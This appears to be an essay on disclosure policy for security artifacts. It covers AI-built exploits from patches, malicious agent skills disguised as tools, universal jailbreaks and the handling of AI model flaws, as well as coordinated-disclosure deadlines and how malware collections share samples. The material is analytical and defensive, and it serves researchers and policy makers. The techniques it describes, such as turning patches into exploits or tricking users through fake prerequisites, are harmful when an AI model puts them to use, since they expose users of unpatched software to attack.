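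The Glasswing firms disclosed far more flaws after they got the model. The number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 large firms, roughly in line with disclosures. But the number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws available.

If so, a typical new exploit may mostly go unused, or may draw attackers away from some other flaw. Publishing another exploit of average quality would then add little harm. An unusually good one could still replace what attackers were using and do more damage.

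The evidence can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate increase, because the programme had only 13 firms, exploitation is rare, and three months is a short time. The mix of flaws had also changed, since the model was finding obscure ones that attackers had not discovered. Mosk therefore shows that exploit code can increase without a matching increase in attacks, but it does not show how often the same flaws would have been attacked if nobody had published exploits for them.

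### What defenders learn from an exploit

The damage that publishing an artifact prevents is harder to measure than the damage it causes, because there is no record of attacks that didn't happen. Researchers can at least check whether exploits help defenders detect attacks.

In *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit*, Shoaib, Suh and colleagues (2026) present Encore, a program that reads a public exploit without running it and writes rules for detecting the same attack in a server's logs. They tested the rules on 45 flaws, with logs of attacks that used exploit code Encore had not read, and the rules detected the attacks on 43 of them.

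Most of these rules only flag requests to the vulnerable part of a website, and a person then has to investigate those requests. For 12 flaws, Encore also produced rules that detected the attack itself, and these raised no false alarms on about 27,000 harmless requests.

The public descriptions of these flaws would not have been enough to write Encore's rules, because they contained only 5 of the 136 specific values, such as file names and web paths, that the rules relied on. Defenders could also have had rules sooner by using public exploits. In 33 cases, an exploit was public before anyone published a detection rule, by a median of 22 days. During that gap, attackers had the exploit and most defenders had no rule.

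In practice, defenders don't seem to have used such head starts well. The Cyentia researchers found that organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploits came out before the patch, compared with 53 days for others. Like the other comparisons, this one is open to doubt, because flaws with early exploits may be harder to fix. But it doesn't support the idea that early publication scares companies into patching sooner.

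Encore also needs only a copy of the exploit, which a researcher could send privately to the people who write detection rules. If they would get it anyway, publishing adds only the protection that comes from everyone else having it, including small companies and researchers whom nobody would think to contact.

### Exploits that AI can build on demand

Publishing an exploit adds less harm if attackers can easily make their own. Until recently, making exploits for the most difficult targets, such as browsers and operating systems, took rare skills.

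In *“No Public PoC” Is Dead* (2026), Anyday Security gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the public advisory and patch for each of several hundred flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. (A PoC, or proof of concept, is a demonstration exploit.) The model produced at least a reproducible crash for more than 200 of them, at a median cost of $25.42. For one Linux flaw, it built an exploit that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $48.65. Anyday could find no public exploit for 80 percent of the flaws for which the model built a working one.

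Anyday offers these exploits to verified defenders, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also doesn't say exactly how many flaws it tried, or how many attempts produced working exploits rather than crashes. The CyberGym and ExploitGym results showed that a crash can be far from a working exploit. Still, the test shows that an attacker can learn a great deal from a patch, which companies have to publish.

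Independent results support the same conclusion. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI systems attacked 209 publicly known memory flaws and succeeded on 161, 167 and 201 of them. This was probably easier than building a full exploit, because the systems were given details of a crash and only had to reproduce the observable signs of an attack.

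Heldt and colleagues also tested models in five private software environments with no public solutions, so the models could not have copied a published exploit. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 out of 1 on attacks, almost the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 0.60, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.13. The researchers chose these environments from software they knew well, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

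The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has tested models on building working exploits under controlled conditions. Mosk reports that Claude Mythos Preview achieved 57 percent of the attack goals, GPT-5.5 41 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 38 percent. Exploits can also cost less than in Anyday's test. According to ProjectDiscovery, a security company, a research system called CVE-Genie built verified exploits for about half of the 2024 and 2025 flaws it tried, at an average of $2.77 each. They probably cost less because the targets were easier.

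In the invented example of a flaw with many unpatched users, suppose attackers would have made three quarters of the 20,000 attempts anyway, using exploits built by AI. Publication then adds 5,000 attempts, 250 successful attacks and $1.25 million of damage. Publishing also helps defenders less, because they could have built the exploit themselves. If the damage prevented also falls by three quarters, to $375,000, the marginal harm drops from $3.5 million to $875,000.

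The total damage doesn't fall, though. Attackers would cause the other $3.75 million in damage whether or not the researchers published, so the marginal harm of publishing can be low because the world has become more dangerous.

AI-built exploits also don't fully replace published ones. Someone has to set up the system, pay for failed runs and check that the result works, whereas a published exploit may be free and already tested. Publication therefore helps attackers with little skill or patience most, and there are many of them. It probably matters less than it used to for skilled groups, which could have built the exploit even before AI made that easier.

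Publishing only part of an artifact protects less than it used to. With memory errors, an attacker who had an input that only crashes the program used to have most of the work left to do. The best models in ExploitGym now turn a substantial share of such inputs into working exploits, so a research team that publishes the crash may be withholding an exploit worth only $25.

Defenders can use the same models to repair software, but the models aren't always as good at repair as at attack. In Heldt and colleagues' private environments, they scored better on repair in two and worse in three. A fix that stops the known exploit may leave the flaw open to another. After the original attack had stopped working, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test periods, some of which covered unfinished repairs. A single published exploit is therefore a weak test of whether a patch works.

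### Few signs of AI in the attack figures

VulnCheck's July 2026 figures don't show the surge in attacks that might be expected if AI has made exploits this cheap. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, looked at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws in that period.

This doesn't contradict Anyday's result, because Garrity counted flaws that AI helped find, while Anyday tested whether AI could write exploits for known flaws. Attackers may use AI to exploit flaws that a person discovered, and these would not be among the 1,061. Defenders privately reported many of the flaws that AI helped find, so users had a chance to update first.

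A more relevant figure from Garrity is the number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication. It was about 200 in the first half of 2026, similar to the figures for 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45 percent in six months. If criminals had been using AI to build exploits from patches on a large scale, the number of flaws attacked this soon should have risen. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of attacks fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which could be an early sign of such use or have some other cause.

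The data end in June, however, and evidence of attacks often takes months to surface. Anyday ran its test in the autumn with a newer model. Attackers could probably build many more exploits than they do, and are probably limited by something else, such as the time it takes to find victims and make money from them. If so, extra exploits from a dataset or a model add little harm for now. AI agents that also carry out the rest of an attack would remove that limit and make both kinds of exploit more dangerous.

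### "It was already public"

Researchers who collect malicious skills or exploits from the internet usually do work that an attacker would otherwise have to do, so their dataset is rarely just a second copy. They defend publishing it on the grounds that criminals put the material there first and anyone could have downloaded it. That defence works for a plain copy, which leads to no extra attempts if the attackers who want the material already have it.

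A dataset of malicious artifacts saves an attacker the work of searching for them. Liu and colleagues went through 98,380 skills to confirm 157 malicious ones. But this saving is shrinking as searching gets cheaper. Etteib and colleagues spent an estimated $34 on the larger of their two models to scan 134,934 skills, although people then had to review the results. An attacker who wants only one malicious skill can also simply write it. Collecting exploits probably adds more harm than collecting skills, because exploits are harder to write.

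Labels help an attacker choose which artifacts to copy. Etteib and colleagues released more than 200 malicious and harmless skills and labeled each malicious one with the method it used. Of the 131 they had confirmed as malicious, 49 made their purpose obvious, sometimes in the title, while 82 were disguised as ordinary tools. The disguised skills are more useful to copy. A list of which scanners miss which skills would be even more useful to an attacker.

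An attacker is more likely to succeed with an artifact that has been verified to work. Public exploit collections contain a lot of junk, and VulnCheck found that much of the growth in exploits in 2025 came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work or was misleading. Guo and colleagues found that invented skills can fail too. If a dataset's makers have run every item, an attacker doesn't have to sort the working items from the broken ones. Exploit-DB has also been a poor guide to attacks compared with exploit kits, which suggests that criminals care whether an exploit is ready to use, not only whether they can get it.

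A dataset may add the most harm by keeping material after a takedown. Etteib and colleagues reported every malicious skill they found to the marketplaces. Once a marketplace deletes a skill, a dataset may hold the only copy that is easy to find. The original criminals still have theirs, so the extra risk comes from imitators. That risk is smaller for skills that fetch their harmful part from a server that has since gone offline, and larger for those whose whole attack is in the text.

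The reply is that defenders gain more than attackers from this work. An attacker needs one skill that works. Someone building a detector needs hundreds, from many sources, with correct labels and harmless examples for comparison, which is much closer to what a dataset provides. Two commercial scanners also left plenty of room for improvement. On 65 malicious skills from Etteib and colleagues' collection, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. Etteib and colleagues' own detector caught 62, but its lead is exaggerated because it was used to help choose the sample.

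This reply is convincing for most malicious skills, because they are so easy to write that a published copy saves an attacker very little work. It is weaker for a tested exploit against software that many people have not updated, where a single file can be all an attacker needs. It is also a better argument for giving the material to people who build detectors than for giving it to everyone. How much a restricted release would lose depends on how many useful defenders it would miss.

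## How does vulnerability research decide when to publish an exploit?

The most important defender against a software flaw is the vendor, the company or project that can fix it. Most vulnerability researchers tell the vendor about a flaw privately, wait for a fix or an agreed deadline, and then publish. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, is a compromise between people who wanted to keep attack details secret and people who wanted to publish everything immediately.

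### Secrecy and full disclosure

In 2001, worms such as Code Red and Nimda spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, blamed both the people who wrote them and the researchers who had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the flaws the worms used. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), he called on the security community to stop "providing blueprints for building these weapons".

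This argument is strongest for software that people are slow to update. Unangst, a software developer, gives the example of a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. The flaw was discovered after someone sent an activist a link to a secret exploit, and the activist forwarded the link instead of opening it. WebKit's developers fixed the flaw, but it later turned up in the Nintendo Switch, which used an old version of WebKit. Before disclosure, only a few people could exploit the flaw, but afterwards anyone could learn how to attack the devices that still had it.

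The cryptographer Bruce Schneier answered Culp within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) and defended full disclosure again in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). Full disclosure means making the details of a flaw public, traditionally without waiting for the vendor. Schneier argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw themselves and the vendor will spend money fixing a problem its customers don't know about. He thought both assumptions were false.

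Culp and Schneier were partly arguing about different things. Culp objected mainly to publishing instructions for attacks. Schneier argued that disclosure puts pressure on vendors, but that pressure doesn't obviously require a working exploit, since a researcher can embarrass a company by explaining what is wrong with its product.

Pressure on vendors may not require publication. *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), a Shostack + Friends blog post replying to Schneier, argues that the threat of disclosure is what makes vendors act. If so, a researcher can get most of the benefit by telling the vendor privately and setting a date for publication.

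### How the deadlines work

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes researchers' reports to vendors, was early to adopt a fixed deadline for publishing flaws. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000), a message to a security mailing list, announced that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish each flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a patch existed.

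When a researcher reports a flaw, CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. If it does, it contacts the vendor and plans to publish a note on day 45. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. Before publication, it can also share the information with others who could help, such as makers of similar products or operators of critical infrastructure.

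CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defends its 45-day deadline. Large organisations already find 45 days difficult, so a shorter deadline wouldn't produce faster fixes. But if CERT/CC kept unfixed flaws secret indefinitely, frustrated researchers would publish them on their own, often with working exploits, to force the vendor to act.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, chose a 90-day deadline for vendors to fix the flaws it reports. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to the team's FAQ (Project Zero, 2019, last updated July 2025).

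From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within the new 90-day deadline, and another 238 within a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a patch nearly ready. Project Zero published the other 60 without a fix. It also reports that one vendor began responding 40 percent faster and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

These figures show that most vendors can meet a 90-day deadline, but not how much of the improvement the deadline caused. Vendors might have become faster anyway, and there is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

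In 2021, Project Zero added a period for users to install the patch. Under this "90+30" policy, which Willis (2021) announced, if a vendor fixed a flaw by day 90, Project Zero kept it secret for 30 days after the fix. For example, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. If the vendor had not released a patch by day 90 and none was imminent, Project Zero published the details that day.

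Project Zero argued that that last case gave attackers little help, because each of its reports typically covered only one flaw in the chain an attacker would need. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could usually find another flaw to use instead. AI-built exploits have since weakened this argument.

### Announcement, details and exploit

People often use "disclosure" for three acts: announcing that a flaw exists, publishing its details, and publishing a working exploit. These acts can happen months apart, and a researcher can do one without going on to the next.

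Since July 2025, Project Zero has published the name of the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) called this announcement "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and explained that it was meant to help companies that build products from other people's components. A chip maker may have a fix for its driver long before phone makers include it in their own updates, and phone makers who see the announcement know to ask for it.

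Project Zero publishes details of where the flaw is and how to trigger it, partly because attackers study patches and soon work out what was wrong, while most defenders lack the resources to do the same. With the details, defenders can check whether a patch is complete or protect a system they can't update yet. Other researchers can use them to look for similar flaws and to design software that prevents that whole class of flaw.

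Project Zero often also includes a proof of concept. It says attackers can almost never use this code as it stands, unless the code is a "full chain", a set of exploits that together take over a device. The code helps defenders decide which patches are urgent, confirm that they understand the flaw and write rules to detect attacks.

How much each step helps an attacker depends on the flaw. For a simple logic mistake, such as a web page that doesn't check a password, an attacker may need only the details of the flaw. Project Zero says that attackers who rely on published flaws wait for easy ones like these, or for someone to leak a finished exploit.

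A patch can also reveal the details of a vulnerability before anyone publishes them. Anybody can compare the old and new code of open-source software, and Project Zero treats a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to public disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it a security fix.

### Public exploit collections

Exploit-DB and Metasploit make exploits available to everyone. Exploit-DB is an archive of exploits that researchers have submitted over many years, in whatever form they wrote them. Metasploit is a free program that packages exploits as interchangeable modules. The user picks a module, enters the address of a target and chooses what happens after a successful break-in. Metasploit is a standard tool for penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems.

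Security professionals accept these collections largely because they can use them to check their own systems. A company may believe it has patched all its servers when an update failed or someone forgot about a second server. Running the real exploit harmlessly shows whether a server is still vulnerable. People who write detection rules also need exploits to work from, as Shoaib and colleagues showed.

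The collections mostly contain exploits for flaws that are already public, so an archive that only copies what researchers have posted elsewhere may add little harm.

Critics can still make Culp's argument, and it applies to Metasploit more than to Exploit-DB. Turning a rough exploit into a reliable module saves time for criminals as well as penetration testers, because neither has to get the exploit working themselves. The finding that exploit kits predict real attacks much better than Exploit-DB does supports this worry, since Metasploit, like a kit, is tested and ready to use. Nobody has cleanly measured how many attacks either collection causes, so their long acceptance is evidence that professionals find them useful but only weak evidence that they do little harm.

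An AI safety dataset of exploits that its makers gathered without testing is closer to an archive than to Metasploit. Makers who package each exploit with a matching target and a script that confirms success have done much of the work that makes Metasploit convenient. Evaluators want this packaging because it makes results reproducible, and some attackers would want it too.

### The flood of 2026

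Coordinated disclosure depends on a vendor having time to fix each flaw and on the flaw staying secret in the meantime. AI made both conditions harder to meet in 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group, counts the flaws that 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux project, add to the CVE list. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the monthly peak for high- and critical-severity flaws was roughly 490. Epoch AI (2026) put June at about 1,550, just over three times that peak, and July reached about 2,500, or five times. Epoch AI first reported June as more than 3.5 times the earlier peak, but the records were later revised.

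The rise continued into the autumn. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 8,492 high and critical flaws reported by all organisations for October 2026, up from 1,718 a year earlier, and 7,995 for November. Part of the increase is probably due to more people looking for flaws, and not only to better tools. The counts leave out flaws that researchers have found but not yet published, and by May Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

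Small projects have few people to handle security reports. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, says the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

The same post quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain cohttp, a library that programs written in OCaml use to handle web traffic. A flaw in the library could let an outsider read server files that should have been private. After the maintainers shared a patch for discussion, Madhavapeddy wrote, requests attempting this kind of attack reached Madhavapeddy's own website "within about ten minutes". Discussing a patch normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considered a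 release within a week or two reasonable. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, the announcement of the fixed version, credits Sapphire Livingstone with finding the flaw and Madhavapeddy with helping to write the fix.

Madhavapeddy took the timing as a sign that automated programs were watching public code for security fixes. That is plausible, but the probes alone don't prove it. Automated scanners have tried this type of attack on websites for years, so some probes might have arrived in those ten minutes anyway.

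Madhavapeddy's other observation is stronger evidence. Knowing only roughly what the flaw was about, Madhavapeddy got AI agents to find the exploit, and so "could have been exploiting it well before the public patch was available" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro did it. This is a single case, and a maintainer who knows the code well may give better hints than an outsider could, but it suggests that even an announcement can be risky if it reveals the kind of flaw. Project Zero's announcements are vaguer, since they name only a product, and a large product gives an attacker far more code to search than a small library does.

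jefftk explains in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that many Linux developers prefer to fix security flaws in public without drawing attention to them, hoping nobody will notice which of the many changes matter. Hyunwoo Kim had reported a flaw called Dirty Frag to the Linux security team under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until a set date. In May, other people spotted the fix in the public code, and one of them publicly explained what it meant. According to Jericho (2026) in *vulnerability embargos are dead*, Kim then decided the embargo was over and posted technical details with a working exploit.

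Some maintainers had already begun to doubt embargoes. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) reproduces an April exchange in which Jeremy Stanley was "sorely tempted" to stop keeping AI-found flaws secret, assuming that others could easily find them too. *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026), written for the software company Red Hat, takes the opposite view, arguing that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust. The US government has proposed more coordination through a programme called Gold Eagle. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the programme's promises were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

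### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their deadlines. Project Zero replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes the details X days after the report, whatever the vendor has done by then. X is now 90, and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

For now, this gives some users more time to install the patch. A flaw fixed on day 47 used to become public on day 77, and will now stay private until day 90. But if the vendor takes the full 90 days, Project Zero now publishes on the day the patch comes out, when almost nobody has installed it, instead of a month later.

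In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) gives several reasons for the change. AI makes it more likely that an attacker will find the same flaw during the waiting period. Attackers can also work out an exploit from a patch almost immediately, so withholding details for 30 days after the patch creates "a false sense of secrecy". Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

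Vendors told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline could expose users to unfixed flaws. Vendors might also rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more serious ones, or decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes a bigger cut to the disclosure window in a single step. For flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the window falls from 90 days to 30 for high and critical severity, and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will still negotiate longer periods for software that is difficult to update, such as critical infrastructure systems.

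| Policy | When details come out | If the vendor patches early | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the report, with exceptions | Same date, unless CERT/CC negotiates another | Possibly sooner |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days after the report | Same date, unless the vendor asks for an earlier one | 7 days |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days after the report | Same date, unless the vendor asks for an earlier one | 7 days |
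| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days (high and critical) or 45 days (others) | Full technical details 30 days after the patch | 7 days |

Anthropic still keeps a quiet period after a patch, though it has shortened it from 45 days to 30, while Project Zero has dropped its own as useless. Silvanovich's argument is convincing about skilled attackers, who can now get an exploit from a patch cheaply, as Anyday's test showed. It is less convincing about people who would use a published exploit but wouldn't bother to make one, because a quiet period still delays them.

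Neither announcement includes figures for how often attackers rediscover a reported flaw or how quickly they exploit a patch. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication did not rise. The new deadlines are therefore based partly on a prediction of what attackers will do.

They will also work only if vendors fix flaws faster. Under the old policy, about 15 percent of the flaws Project Zero reported were still unfixed on day 90, though many of those vendors were probably relying on the grace period. Anthropic has had trouble keeping to its own deadline. It had not published some serious flaws more than 90 days after reporting them, and is now giving the software's maintainers another 30 days.

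A recent case shows what a 30-day limit could mean. The security company Wiz used AI to find flaws in PHP, the language behind much of the web, that let an outsider run code on WordPress and Drupal sites. In the planned timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, Wiz reported the flaws on 24 August and the PHP team acknowledged them on 21 September. Patches and public details were due on 21 October, 58 days after the report and just inside Project Zero's next deadline. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the details public two days after the PHP team started work on a fix. The shorter deadline might have made the team respond sooner, but might also have left a large part of the web open to attack.

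### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

All these policies work best when a flaw has an owner who can fix it and get the fix to users. Some software and hardware flaws don't meet that condition. Project Zero waited 216 days to publish Spectre and Meltdown, which came from the design of processors and affected products from many companies. Such cases are rare in software and hardware, where Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reports only five exceptions in 12 years, but they may be common with AI models.

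Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026 counts a weakness as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, is widely regarded as undesirable, gives malicious people meaningful help in doing concrete harm soon, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. Conventional security holes qualify, as do a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of harmful request.

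Transluce handles flaws in AI models much as Project Zero would. It generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both agree to wait longer because the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. If the same attack might work on other companies' models, Transluce may warn those companies too. This matters more for AI than for most software, because one jailbreak prompt can work on models from several developers, and a fix by one doesn't protect the others' models.

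Transluce sets no deadline for behavioural flaws such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and manipulation, and decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer would make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect anyone. Secrecy about sycophancy usually wouldn't, because nobody knows how to remove the problem completely, criminals gain little from hearing about it, and users who know which models are sycophantic can choose a different one.

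A universal jailbreak for an open-weight model can do especially lasting harm, but because no feasible fix exists, it doesn't clearly meet Transluce's definition of a security vulnerability. Transluce handles this case with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to do more harm than good, and the policy specifically mentions open-weight models. The decision is then whether to publish the prompt at all, since waiting 60 days would achieve very little if the prompt still works just as well afterward.

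Even for hosted models, it can be hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a jailbreak. The developer may block the exact prompt it received while slightly different ones still work. Transluce therefore reserves the right to hold back some of its attack prompts, even when it publishes representative examples, so it can later test whether the underlying weakness is gone.

The policy leaves Transluce a lot of discretion. Its main commitments are only to what Transluce will "generally" do, Transluce may skip the warning for developers who retaliate against researchers, and a confidentiality agreement with a developer can override the rest. Some of this discretion is unavoidable while nobody has much experience with such cases, but outsiders could check compliance more easily if the policy set a fixed number of days.

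Other evaluators may soon have similar policies. Transluce wrote its own to comply with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities they discover during those evaluations. The requirement covers a jailbreak that an evaluator finds while testing a model, but not a collection of other people's malicious skills that a research team downloaded.

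Of the artifacts in AI safety datasets, exploits fit the software disclosure model best. Most exploit benchmarks use old flaws that vendors have already patched, so their makers mainly need to consider how many users haven't installed the patches. If an agent finds a new flaw during a test, the evaluator can report it to the vendor like any other flaw.

For malicious skills, the marketplace is the nearest equivalent to a vendor, and it can delete a skill within hours of a report. But deletion removes only one copy of an attack, and anyone can upload another skill that uses the same method. A fake prerequisite, for example, tricks people into installing it, and no update to the agent will reliably prevent that. Dataset makers should still report malicious skills before publishing them, to protect people who might install them from the marketplace. After that, waiting longer to publish gains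 little unless the marketplace is building a defence against the method itself, and the more important decision is who should get the files.

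## How do malware collections share live samples?

Antivirus researchers have been deciding who should get dangerous files for more than 35 years. They exchange live samples, meaning malicious files that still run, because no single company sees every attack. Antivirus products traditionally recognise a malicious file by a signature, a pattern found in that file but not in harmless ones, and a company needs a copy of the file to write the signature. Frantzen's *Malware samples* reports that when the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, asked its readers for malware that antivirus products were missing, most of the people who replied were not seeing the same malware.

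Academics have access to even less malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) explains that large security companies collect malware from their customers' computers and swap it under private agreements. Independent researchers can subscribe to commercial feeds, but many can't afford them.

### From closed circles to public archives

Early antivirus researchers worked in closed groups. The Computer Antivirus Research Organization (CARO), founded in 1990, lets members decide whether to reveal their membership. Its workshops admit at most about 130 experts and forbid photography. Some exchanges are still closed to outsiders. AMTSO, an industry body for antivirus testing, restricts its shared threat list to members, who must register as a tester, vendor or academic (*RTTL License Agreement*, 2020).

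Hobbyists ran open archives such as VX Heaven, which offered malware to anyone until police action forced it offline. It returned in 2013 and closed for good in 2014, according to Red Hot Cyber, whose account is sympathetic to the site.

VirusTotal, launched in 2004, automated much of the exchange. Anyone can upload a suspicious file, about 70 antivirus products scan it, and the companies that make those products can get copies of malware their products missed. Some companies used the results without contributing any of their own, so VirusTotal cut off their unlimited access, as Silicon UK's *VirusTotal Policy Change Sparks Battle Between Security’s ‘Old Guard’ And New Generation* reports.

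VirusShare opened in 2011. MalShare followed in 2013 and let anyone who registered download its whole collection. According to the security company SentinelOne, critics told MalShare's founder that this would show attackers what defenders could see. An attacker who finds their own malware in a public archive knows it has been discovered and can switch to something else. Ten years later, MalShare had thousands of users, which shows that researchers wanted it but doesn't settle whether the critics were right.

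A hobbyist who missed VX Heaven started vx-underground in 2019. The Swiss organisation abuse.ch opened MalwareBazaar the next year. In *Introducing MalwareBazaar* (2020), abuse.ch complained that researchers who read about a new sample often had to register on yet another site to get it, and then faced a daily limit or a fee.

### Who can download the files

The table compares four of these collections with AndroZoo, a University of Luxembourg archive of Android apps. VirusTotal's prices were announced in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025), and its size is a lower bound based on how many newly uploaded files Joyce and colleagues selected for their dataset. MalwareBazaar's rules come from abuse.ch's *Terms of Use* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

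| Collection | Size | Who can download | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusShare | 41.7 million files | People who ask by email and receive an invitation | No scraping; VirusShare can revoke access |
| VirusTotal | At least 3.2 million | Paying customers, from $5,000 a year (scanning is free) | The $5,000 tier is for non-commercial use |
| MalwareBazaar | 1.1 million samples | Anyone with an account | Volume limits; businesses may have to pay; no AI training without consent |
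| vx-underground | About 35 million samples | Anyone | Users bear the risk |
| AndroZoo | 27.4 million apps, both harmless and malicious | Researchers who apply from an institutional email address | No commercial use; at most 500,000 apps in six months |

Many of these restrictions have little to do with danger. VirusTotal charges money and rewards companies that contribute. MalwareBazaar limits direct downloads to 2,000 files a day per internet address because its hosting company charges heavily for traffic, according to abuse.ch's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. AndroZoo's *Access Conditions* deal largely with copyright. Applicants must consider whether their local law allows them to download the apps, and must not use them to open an app store. VirusShare is a better precedent for an AI research team that wants to restrict access on safety grounds. It requires an invitation "for safety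 reasons", though it welcomes "the morbidly curious" as well as security researchers.

AndroZoo checks its users most carefully. A faculty member or someone else in a permanent post must agree to the conditions, and the access key expires after six months. Even with these checks, more than 2,000 researchers had asked for access by 2024, and users were downloading about 500,000 apps a day.

The rules on passing files to others vary too. AndroZoo forbids it without explicit consent. VirusTotal's *Terms of Service* (2021), since replaced, banned republishing and let people use samples only to detect and prevent malware. MalwareBazaar's current terms ban copying "the Platforms" without consent, so it is unclear whether a researcher may send a colleague one sample. vx-underground publishes malware source code on GitHub, where anyone can copy it.

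VirusShare distributes its bulk archives as torrents, so people who download them also upload them to others. VirusShare (2020) acknowledges that it has no practical way to change an archive after sharing it, even if a file turns out to be harmless. It can revoke a person's account but can't take back files they already have.

VirusShare and MalwareBazaar both put samples in password-protected archives and publish the password on their websites. The password makes people less likely to run malware by accident and stops security software from deleting the file during transfer, but it doesn't restrict access. Researchers open the samples on isolated machines. MalwareBazaar also asks people not to upload worms or file infectors, which spread by themselves. It doesn't give a reason, but these would do the most damage if they escaped from a laboratory.

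Hosting companies sometimes block or restrict malware samples as well. The file host Mediafire suspended public access to the samples of Contagio, a malware research blog, after Google flagged them as harmful, according to *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers*. The founder of vx-underground said in an interview, *How vx-underground is building a hacker's dream library*, that web hosts that accepted neo-Nazi sites had refused to store malware.

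### Hashes, features and disarmed files

Researchers can share a lot of useful information about malware without sharing a file that runs. The simplest substitute is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, but nobody can turn a hash back into the file. Companies can use a list of hashes to block known malware, and researchers can use it to check whether two datasets overlap. But researchers can't use it to study what the malware does or to train a detector for new malware.

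But anyone with access to a large repository can also use a hash to find the file. *RS-Del* (2023) used the hashes from a dataset published without its raw files to download the malicious ones from VirusShare. It had no such source for the harmless files, so it took some from a Windows machine. Publishing hashes can therefore work like a gated release in which the repository, not the dataset's makers, controls who gets the files, but only while the repository stays open.

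EMBER, first released in 2018, adds extracted features, which are measurements of each file such as its size, how often each byte value occurs and what its header contains. The original covered 1.1 million Windows programs. EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files of six types, including Android apps and PDFs, with up to 2,568 numbers for each. Researchers can train a detector on these numbers without handling malware. Joyce and colleagues trained one that caught 94 percent of the malicious files in the test set and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless ones.

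Features can also support a harder test without live files. EMBER2024 includes features from 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. In the ordinary test, the detector rated a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.7 percent of the time. When the malicious file came from the evasive set, this fell to 95.4 percent, so the detector made about 15 times as many mistakes.

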